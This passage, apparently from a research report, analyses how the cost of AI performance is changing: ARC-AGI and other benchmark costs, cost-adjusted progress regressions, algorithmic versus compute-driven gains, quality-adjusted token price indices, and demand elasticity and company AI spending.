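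Most of the fall in cost appears to come from the lower list price. Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, which alone would cut the cost of a task to 20% of what it was with Astra. The further saving of about a quarter, which brings the cost down to 15%, presumably comes from using fewer tokens. OpenAI set both prices, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fivefold difference reflects Sol being cheaper to run and how much reflects a higher margin on Astra. Either way, a customer who needed Astra's level of performance in September and could wait until late November saved 85%.

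## What the best available performance costs, and what a fixed budget buys

The cost of achieving the best available score has been rising on several tests. Gundlach and colleagues identified the record-holding models on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and AIME between April 2024 and November 2025, and calculated what it cost to run each benchmark on them. That cost rose by a factor of roughly 3 to 18 a year, while the price of a fixed score in the same data fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

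The cost of the best available performance can rise even as the price of a given level of performance falls, because new records take more computation. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of inference becoming ten times cheaper while a further gain at the frontier takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. For instance, an answer of 30,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens costs 30 cents. After a tenfold price cut, the same answer costs 3 cents, but a new record that takes 3 million tokens costs $3.00, which is ten times what the old record cost originally and 100 times what it costs now.

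Even at the low end of both ranges, a buyer who wants record performance pays about 15 times what last year's record now costs. Gundlach and colleagues argue that expensive inference slows developers' work, because they have to run their own models many times during reinforcement learning and testing. They add that if frontier cost keeps rising, only large organisations may be able to afford the best models.

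The evidence for this range is thin because only seven data points on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests come from record-setting models. Frontier cost is also unstable, since a single release can raise it sharply or bring it back down.

### The price of o3's score on ARC-AGI-1

On the ARC-AGI puzzles, the cost of the best available performance started extremely high and then fell sharply. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that connects them and produce the exact grid that completes a new pair. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 hidden puzzles at $26 per puzzle when it made 6 attempts at each, and 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle when it made 1,024.

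These costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold the version that ARC Prize tested. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reported the original estimate of $6,677 for running the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles, which works out at $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of another model, o1-pro, which was ten times as high. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the estimate for the expensive setting had risen from about $3,000 a task to possibly $30,000. The current estimate dates from December 2025 and uses o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. Any calculation of how much cheaper o3's score has become depends heavily on which of these prices it starts from.

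The table shows later results from ARC Prize and from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026).

| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | by February 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 |
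| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | by February 2026 | 96% | $7.17 |

When GPT-5.2 Pro passed o3's score, ARC Prize announced, in a statement Willison quotes, that efficiency had improved 390-fold in one year. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the improvement to about 2,400-fold. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, so in 14 months the price of matching o3 fell from about 900 times the human price to less than half the human price.

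Vahdati and colleagues are sceptical of the 390-fold figure, arguing that it mostly reflects fewer parallel samples and involved no algorithmic breakthrough. In both o3 runs, each sample took about 56,000 tokens, or around $4.50 at the current estimate. The expensive run, with 1,024 samples, was certainly wasteful, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher for the price of two or three of them. The cheaper run, with six samples, allows a fairer comparison. Gemini 3 Flash beat it by nine points at about a 150th of the cost. Using fewer samples can explain at most a factor of six of that fall, so most of it must have come from better models and cheaper tokens.

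Some of the improvement may also have come from familiarity with the test, since developers had another year to prepare for such puzzles. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, provides a partial check. In December 2024, ARC Prize expected o3 to score under 30% on it, even at the expensive setting. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 a task, so the improvement extended beyond the older puzzles.

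Frontier cost also fell on ARC-AGI-2. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% at $77.16 a task, and by February 2026 it scored 84.6% at $13.62. On ARC-AGI-1, scores are near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% in July 2026, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders.

The most expensive runs are now on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The same model reached the record score of 99.9% for about $19,000 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves.

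More reasoning also sometimes cost less. With the standard harness, Astra cost about $26,000 to run at its highest effort setting and nearly $50,000 at its lowest, where it scored only 35.2%. This is probably because a model that understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves. Higher scores usually cost more, but they can cost less when a task has many steps and mistakes are expensive.

### Whether o3's jump survives a cost adjustment

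The last 12 points of o3's score came mostly from using about 172 times as much computing power, or 5 points per tenfold increase. Across the systems that Vahdati and colleagues surveyed, a tenfold increase in cost went with about 15 more points. Points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, but even in logits, which adjust for this, o3 gained only 0.36 per tenfold increase in computing power. That is close to the 0.3 that OpenAI's o1 gained on AIME from a vote among 64 answers, and far below what o1 gained from longer reasoning.

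The 75.7% score holds up much better after adjusting for computing power. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had scored 5%, and the best o1 result was 32%. Since the expensive o3 run used more than 1,000 times as much computing power as o1's cheapest run, the cheaper o3 run must have used at least 6 times as much. At the survey's rate of 15 points per tenfold increase, a 6-fold difference would add 12 points, and a 30-fold difference would add 22. The gap between o1's best score and o3's cheaper run was 44 points. The adjustment is rough because the rate comes from comparing different systems, but it leaves at least half the gap unexplained. ARC Prize reached a similar view of the older models, writing that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

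o3's lead over specialised programs was smaller. The best entry in the 2024 ARC Prize competition scored 55.5% under tight limits on computing power, and ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of entries from many teams could reach 81%, though on a different set of hidden puzzles. Still, this shows that a high score did not require a model as expensive as o3. OpenAI had also trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The cost-adjusted jump is therefore strong evidence that reasoning models were better than earlier chatbots at these puzzles, but weaker evidence of a jump in general ability.

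### What a fixed budget buys

The ARC Prize competition measures performance on a fixed budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives that budget as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams competed on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and the best scored 24%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash could score 33.6% within the same budget, at 23 cents a puzzle. The two scores come from different hidden sets, so the gap is only approximate. The best score without a budget limit was 84.6%.

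For most benchmarks, nobody has run such a competition for long enough to show a trend. Gundlach and colleagues instead estimate how fast scores would have risen if the cost of running the benchmark had stayed the same. They fit two equations to the same models:

logit(score) = α + β·t

logit(score) = α′ + β′·t + γ·log(price)

Here t is the date in years and price is the cost of running the benchmark. β is the yearly gain in logits when cost can vary, β′ is the yearly gain at equal cost, and γ is the gain associated with a higher price on the same date. If β′ is much lower than β, much of the progress came with higher spending.

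| Benchmark and models | Data points | Yearly gain without cost control | Yearly gain with cost control | Gain per tenfold price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Pareto models | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPQA Diamond, record-setting models | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Pareto models | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified, record-setting models | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
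| AIME, Pareto models | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| AIME, record-setting models | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 | −1.50 |

Among Pareto models on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost cuts the yearly gain almost in half, from 1.30 logits to 0.68. Over a year, a score of 50% would rise to 79% at the first rate and 66% at the second. On the other two tests, the control reduces the gain by only 15–19%.

It would be easy to conclude that money matters less in mathematics and programming than in science questions, but the last column points the other way. On AIME, a tenfold higher price went with 1.50 logits, far more than on GPQA Diamond. What differs is how much costs rose. In a pair of regressions like this,

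β = β′ + γ·δ

where δ is the yearly rise in the logarithm of the price among the models in the sample. On GPQA Diamond, δ is (1.30 − 0.68)/0.57, or 1.09 factors of ten, so the cost of Pareto models rose about 12-fold a year. The same calculation gives only about a twofold rise on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Higher spending explains little of the progress there because spending per run did not rise much. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved these skills without directly raising the cost of inference.

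The result for GPQA Diamond depends on which models one studies. Controlling for cost changes nothing among the seven record-setting data points, but seven points are too few to be conclusive, particularly since release date alone explains 97% of the variation in their scores. The AIME result shows how unreliable such small samples are. Taken literally, its negative price coefficient means that paying ten times as much for a record model lowers its score.

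Gundlach and colleagues also say that the frontier advanced 48% faster than cost-adjusted progress on GPQA Diamond, 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME. These figures compare record-setting models without a control for cost to Pareto models with one, so they mix the effect of cost with the difference between the two groups of models. The comparison within the Pareto group isolates the effect of cost better.

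Even that comparison shows only an association. Expensive models are often larger and better trained, so part of the estimated price effect may reflect quality that the developer could later offer for less. Charts of the best score under various budget limits don't rely on the regression, but broadly agree with it. On GPQA Diamond, progress was slower at lower budgets and levelled off. On AIME, buyers with small budgets kept up well. One model that cost $0.10 per run matched what a $1.00 model had achieved three months earlier. At the average rate of decline in AIME prices, closing a tenfold gap would take about 11 months.

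As a further check, we can put the ranges for how fast frontier cost rose and fixed-performance prices fell into the formula for the share of progress bought with higher spending. This gives a share between about 30% and 65%. "Roughly half" is therefore a reasonable estimate for GPQA Diamond up to late 2025, but not a general rule for AI progress.

### Larger training runs or better algorithms

The cost controls above cover inference only. Developers also buy performance by spending more on training, and researchers try to separate this from algorithmic progress, which lets them reach the same performance with less computation. They usually treat the two as multiplying each other:

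effective compute = A × C

C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods. If A doubles, a training run achieves what previously took twice as many operations.

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli reports that the group found the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. Their 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

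Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the same idea to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, and they find that a power law describes this relation well:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Testing this required models that differed in training compute but not in methods, so the study used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which comes in several sizes. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slopes were similar. Once each family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The evidence is limited to two families, most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten somewhat at the top.

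Given γ, the growth of the time horizon implies a growth rate for effective compute. Removing the known growth of training compute leaves algorithmic progress, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at about 3.5-fold a year. Frontier training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Tadepalli calculates from these rates that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, with a range of 31% to 71%. A separate calculation based on a capability index gives 52%.

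With an even split, less than half the progress might continue if training runs stopped growing, because researchers also need computing power for experiments to find better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the long-run growth of A is proportional to the growth of experimental compute, so if all computing for research grows half as fast, time horizons do too. The model assumes that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. If more or better researchers could make up for fewer experiments, progress would slow by less.

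Multiplying A by C also assumes that a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale. In a separate study, which Tadepalli summarises, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without certain innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale and only a factor of about 2.6 from changes whose benefit does not. Many of the best ideas were thus valuable mainly because training runs became so large, and crediting the gain to algorithms alone would be misleading.

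Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which appears to contradict the even split. Their regression covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It explains each model's score, in logits, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by training compute, progress shared by all developers over time, the developer's own advantage, and factors specific to the model.

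The table shows how they account for two changes. The best score in their data rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% was initially Google's Flan-UL2 and later Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which is smaller.

| Contribution in logits | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
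| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first case, training compute explains more than the entire gain, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than a typical OpenAI model would have with that much compute. But the comparison starts below the frontier. Llama 2 70B was the best early model in the dataset, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold in the 19 months from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. At the usual frontier rate of 4.5-fold a year, it would have grown about 11-fold. At Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79 logits per tenfold increase, an 11-fold rise would add 0.8 logits, about the same as shared progress. Most of the apparent conflict with the even split therefore comes from the choice of starting model.

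The slope is also uncertain. It falls to 0.47 when Mertens and colleagues use only the larger models of major developers, which makes the 5,000-fold increase worth 1.7 logits instead of 2.9. They relied on outside estimates of training compute for many proprietary models, but their main conclusion held without those models. They also excluded reasoning models, and found that frontier progress depended less on training compute when they included them. The 80–90% figure is best read as a description of one dataset from before reasoning models became dominant.

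They estimate that shared progress produced a 7.5-fold gain between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. This matches Whitfill and colleagues' rate, but all of the gain came between the first period and the second, which began in late 2023. For major developers alone, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that there was no shared progress.

### Why catching up is faster than advancing

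In the second column of the table, the training compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 operations. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. The data cover at most 26 months from the first model to reach that score, so compute fell at least 6-fold a year in the first case and 60-fold a year in the second. Both rates are far faster than the rate of shared progress in the same study.

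Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached. Researchers can observe it by finding, at each date, the model that reached that level with the least training computation. Frontier algorithmic progress is the performance that better methods add to the largest training runs. It is harder to observe because it depends on how the old methods would have performed with today's computing power.

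Several things speed up catching up without moving the frontier by the same factor:

- A strong model can produce training data for a weak one or serve as its teacher.
- Once one company has shown that something is possible, others know that it is worth attempting and often learn how it was done.
- Experiments on small models are cheap, so developers can try many more of them.
- A small model can concentrate on the skills that the benchmark tests.

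Minitron 4B is an example of the first. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 operations appear to cover only this last stage, not the much larger amount of computation used to train the original. The low figure is the right one for a company that already has a strong model, but it is a poor guide to what a developer starting from nothing would need.

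The highest widely discussed estimate of catch-up progress is about 60-fold a year. It comes from an informal analysis that combined estimates of training compute with Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score level, the analysis fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the rates across levels was 57-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold.

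Critics pointed out that the rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year, a sign that the method is very sensitive to a few models. They also suspected that the lines started from models such as Grok 3, which had used an unusually large amount of computing power for their ability. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, so this effect explains only a small part of the result.

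Other objections are harder to dismiss. Later models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, and reasoning models move part of the cost from training to inference, where this method does not count it. The analyst's overall expectation for the following year was lower, at 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. A leading critic expected the measured fall to be about 13-fold and thought even that overstated true catch-up progress, but agreed that the older figure of 3-fold was too low.

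| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Algorithmic share of growth in time horizons | 3.5-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress across developers | about 3.5-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Smallest model scoring 15%, major developers | at least 6-fold |
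| Mertens and colleagues | Smallest model scoring 15%, all developers | at least 60-fold |
| Informal analysis | Least training compute for a fixed index score | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted average) |

The first three rows are closer to what a frontier developer gains from better methods, and the last three to what a follower gains once another developer has reached a given level of performance. Multiplying a frontier developer's training budget by 60 to represent a year of algorithmic progress would therefore greatly overstate how far its next model will advance. Using a factor of 3 for a follower would greatly overstate how long others will need to train a model that matches today's best.

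## Price per token, price per task and total spending

The prices discussed so far are for selected models, either the cheapest to reach a score or the best at a given date. Most companies use a mixture of models, and their spending also depends on how much work they give the models. Three people in the same company can therefore give different but correct answers when asked whether AI is getting cheaper.

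### Three factors in a bill

The cost of using AI is the product of three quantities:

total spending = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose an insurer uses AI to check claims. The next year, it switches to a cheaper model, lets the model reason for longer, and sends it more claims. The figures are invented.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | 10-fold fall |
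| Tokens per claim | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5-fold rise |
| Price per claim | $0.10 | $0.05 | 2-fold fall |
| Number of claims | 1 million | 6 million | 6-fold rise |
| Total bill | $100,000 | $300,000 | 3-fold rise |

Within one company, the engineer who buys the tokens can see the price per token fall tenfold while the manager of the claims department sees the cost per claim fall by half and the finance director sees the total AI bill triple.

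Log points add up, so they show how much each factor contributed to the change in spending. The price cut contributed −2.30, the extra tokens per claim +1.61 and the extra claims +1.79, for a total of +1.10, or a threefold rise. On this scale, the longer reasoning alone offset 70% of the price cut. It may have been worth the cost if it caught more errors, but the bill doesn't measure that.

In the real market, token prices are public, but the other two factors in the formula mostly are not, so evidence becomes scarcer with each later factor.

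### The price of the same model over time

A matched-model index follows each product's own price from month to month and averages the changes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks software prices this way in its consumer price index. Zhu applied the method to AI, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Most of the prices were recovered from archived web pages. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average model's price per token fell by only 0.07 log points a year, or about 7%.

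The fall is small partly because the owners of closed models seldom change their prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. The weekly chance that a provider changed a model's price was 1.8% for closed models and 5.5% for open ones. Weighted by use, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%.

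Buyers get improvements mainly through new models, which often cost the same as the ones they replace. For example, Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers who switched got a better model, but a matched-model index recorded no change because a new model has no earlier price for comparison.

Developers do sometimes make large price cuts to existing models, but each cut has little effect on an index that gives every listing equal weight. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna lowered the natural log of that price by 1.61. In an index of about 300 listings, as Zhu's was by July 2026, that would lower the average by only about half a percent, however many people used Luna.

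### A price index at constant capability

Zhu built a quality-adjusted price index to include the gains from new models. Economists have long used the same approach, called hedonic pricing, for computers, whose prices can stay level while the machines get faster.

The first step is to estimate each model's capability, θ, from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a formula much like the ECI's. Ten benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models put the two groups on the same scale.

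The second step relates price to capability:

ln(price) = α + β·θ + δ_t + error

β measures how much more a capable model costs than a weaker one on sale in the same month. The month effect, δ_t, is the part of the price that all models share in month t once the equation has allowed for capability. If δ_t falls by 0.1 from one month to the next, a model of any given capability has become about 10% cheaper.

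Suppose β is 0.7, so that one extra unit of capability doubles the price. The average model costs $2 both this year and next, but next year's is one unit more capable. A model that capable would cost $4 this year, so the price at constant capability halves even though the average price stays the same.

The premium for capability changes over time, so Zhu re-estimates the equation in overlapping 13-month windows and joins the latest monthly change from each. In one version, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost 3.5 times as much in the first window and 1.9 times as much in the last.

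Zhu's main estimate is that prices at constant capability fell by 0.51 log points a year, about seven times the matched-model rate, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. The equation also splits the change into two parts:

change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 log points a year. Adjusting for their gains in capability subtracts 0.58, so the capability-adjusted price fell by 0.51 log points a year, entirely because the models improved.

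### How firm the estimate is

Half of the fall occurred in two months, February and September 2025, and in both it came from new releases. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from China, was the largest contributor to the February drop. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, two small OpenAI models, produced most of the September drop. Starting the calculation a month later, after the February drop, lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

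The index rose by an estimated 0.05 log points over the seven months from January to July 2026, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. A fall of 0.19 would be an annual rate of decline of about 28%, so the decline may not have stopped.

Zhu's first version, from August 2026, reported much faster price declines of 0.73 log points a year at constant capability and 0.10 for matched models, or about 2.1-fold and 1.1-fold. It included one more month of data, with prices taken from live web pages instead of archived ones. The live pages listed a different selection of models. The index dropped by about a third in that month, although the median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August. Zhu attributed the drop to the change of source and removed the month.

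Errors in the capability scores also affect the result. Some models have scores on only a few benchmarks, so their θ is uncertain. Zhu's main method replaces each θ with 20 random draws from its plausible range. This weakens the measured relation between capability and price, so β is too small and gains in capability count for too little. Treating the estimates as exact gives a fall of 0.89 log points a year, and a standard statistical correction gives 0.75. Zhu does not know which treatment is right.

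The choice of benchmarks matters as much. Six of the ten linking benchmarks behaved differently for newer and older models, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing them, like the first version's shift of 0.49 log points, barely changed the ranking of models but slowed the price decline considerably. The three treatments then gave declines of 0.34, 0.35 and 0.38 instead of 0.51, 0.75 and 0.89. When the estimates were treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable had a price 2.7 times as high before the removal and 1.6 times as high after it. The models on sale had improved by about 1.5 standard deviations in either case, but after the removal that improvement was worth only half as much in log points.

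A range of 0.34 to 0.89 log points a year, or a 1.4- to 2.4-fold annual fall, therefore summarizes Zhu's results better than any single figure. Every central estimate in this range is well above the matched-model rate, though two of the six intervals include zero decline.

### Why a 13-fold fall can also be right

Roodman's average price decline of 13-fold a year, or 2.54 log points, is five times as fast as Zhu's main estimate. An obvious explanation is that Roodman tracked the lowest price for reaching a given score, while Zhu averaged over all the models for sale. If one company releases a much cheaper model and a hundred others keep their prices, the lowest price drops steeply but the average barely changes.

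However, Zhu also tracked the cheapest models, and their prices fell much more slowly than 13-fold.

| What the series tracks | Period | Fall in log points per year | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own token price | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Token price at constant capability, main estimate | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| Cheapest token price above the median capability of January 2025 | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
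| Cheapest token price above the 75th percentile of January 2025 | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| 56 models with usage data, weighted equally | 2025 | 1.94 | 7 |
| The same 56 models, weighted by tokens used | 2025 | 3.07 | 22 |
| Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score (Roodman) | 2023 to 2026 | 2.54 | 13 |

At least two other differences probably contribute. First, Zhu's thresholds are the median and upper quartile of the models on sale in January 2025. The best models had already passed those levels, and prices fall more slowly for older levels. Prices fell faster at Zhu's higher threshold than at the lower one, which fits this pattern. Second, Zhu measured the price per token, while Roodman measured the price per answer, which also includes any savings from models that need fewer tokens.

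The equal weighting of listings also seems to matter. In the two rows for the 56 models, weighting by use raised the rate from 7-fold to 22-fold, probably because developers moved quickly to the models that offered the most for their money. This check covers one year and one marketplace, so Zhu treats it as evidence only that weighting makes the measured fall faster. The weighted interval runs from about 5-fold to 58-fold. Because 13-fold is within the intervals for both rows, the gap between the two studies may be much smaller for the models that people use.

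### What buyers paid per token

Buyers did not necessarily spend less per token as capability became cheaper. Demirer and colleagues calculated the usage-weighted average price on OpenRouter in 2025. Input tokens stayed close to $1 per million, and output tokens moved between about $2 and $4 without a lasting fall. By contrast, the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold over two years, or about 32-fold a year.

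Developers used the improvement to move to better models. On the version of the Intelligence Index that Demirer and colleagues used, which runs from 0 to 1, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 by the end of the year. Yet most developers did not buy the best model available. In December 2025, the top model scored above 0.7, while nine tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less.

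Similarly, Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that the average selling price of notebook computers has risen because of a shift to higher-quality models. The average price paid reflects both changes in prices and changes in what people buy, so it is useful for budgeting but a poor measure of inflation.

### From tokens to tasks

The first version of Zhu's paper also claimed that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. The November version withdraws the claim.

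To convert token prices into task prices, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis had measured these token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to earlier months as well. As a result, two thirds of the observations use a count from a later date, and the index does not reflect any updates that made a model wordier or more concise in the meantime.

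Three versions of the calculation, starting in different months, gave yearly changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 log points. All the intervals include zero. The first version starts in April 2025, and its interval runs from a 46% fall to a fourfold rise a year. These results therefore don't show whether tasks are getting cheaper.

Counting only output tokens can also leave out more than half the cost of an agent's task, as it would for GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index.

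The FrontierMath comparison in Epoch AI's reply to Ord avoids these problems by using two actual runs with similar scores. GPT-5.2 at low effort used about a ninth as many output tokens as OpenAI's earlier o4-mini at high effort. Each token cost almost three times as much, but the cost of the same performance still fell at a rate of about 5-fold a year.

A newer model can use fewer tokens to reach the same score because it solves problems directly where a weaker model tries many approaches, or because its developers trained it to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so costs may fall more slowly in ordinary use than on benchmarks.

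The FrontierMath example covers only one pair of models on one test, but it shows that a better model can reach the same result without using more tokens. Much of the growth in token use comes from people giving models harder work or asking for better answers. An insurer that keeps checking claims to the same standard could see its cost per claim fall, but it might save nothing if it keeps raising the standard.

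### When cheaper use raises total spending

Whether a price cut raises or lowers the total bill depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage increase in use for each 1% fall in price. If p is the price and Q the quantity used, total spending is p × Q, and for small changes

change in ln(spending) = (1 − ε) × change in ln(price)

When ε is above one, the bracket is negative, so spending rises as the price falls. If elasticity is constant, a tenfold fall in price has the following effects.

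| Elasticity | Use afterwards | Spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as much | 1.3 times as much |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

Use grows in every row, but spending grows only in the last two. People often call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts elasticity above one for AI because lower prices make more uses worthwhile. That is a plausible reason for use to grow, but it does not show that use grows fast enough to raise spending.

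Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand for tokens using open-weight models that several companies host at different prices. They compared hosts of the same model on the same day, so differences between models could not distort the result. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. The standard error is 0.22, so elasticities from roughly 0.7 to 1.5 are consistent with the data.

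Even the estimate of 1.1 is too high for the market as a whole. When one host cuts its price, some of its new customers come from rival hosts of the same model, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that short-run price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending. They don't rule out a rise in the long run, since companies may need months or years to build products around cheaper AI.

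*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic. Businesses with critical tasks keep paying for expensive models, while usage by hobbyists and automated systems is more sensitive to price. The study found some evidence that people used very cheap, fast models for far more tasks.

A discount on two GPT-5.6 models greatly increased their use. According to *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily token use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, the most powerful version, which had no discount, rose only 1.11-fold. At these volumes, spending on Luna rose unless its discount was more than 93%, and spending on Terra rose unless its discount was more than 82%.

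This is probably strong evidence of high elasticity for these two models on this marketplace, but it is weaker evidence about total demand. The two models' share of OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and some of the added use may have come from rival models or from customers who had previously bought elsewhere. Use of other companies' models rose slightly during the discount, so the added use did not come simply from a fall in theirs, though they might have grown faster without the discount.

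Growth in total spending is even weaker evidence. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) called falling computing costs and rising total spending a "Classic Jevons Paradox". But models also became more capable over the same period, and companies would have found more uses for them even if prices had not changed. On OpenRouter, the average price per token was flat through 2025 while use grew enormously, so a fall in the average price cannot explain the growth.

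A simple calculation of elasticity from the insurer's figures can be misleading. The price per token fell 10-fold and token use rose 30-fold, which would imply an elasticity of 1.5. The price per claim fell 2-fold and the number of claims rose 6-fold, which would imply 2.6. Neither is a true elasticity if the insurer sent more claims because the new model made fewer mistakes.

### Company spending and inference capacity

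Customers' spending on AI is growing fast. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. These totals include subscriptions as well as tokens sold to developers. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' yearly spending on API tokens alone grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025.

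The companies' own spending on computing is growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI in November 2026. Epoch AI also reported that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Much of this money goes into training. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures collected by Epoch AI.

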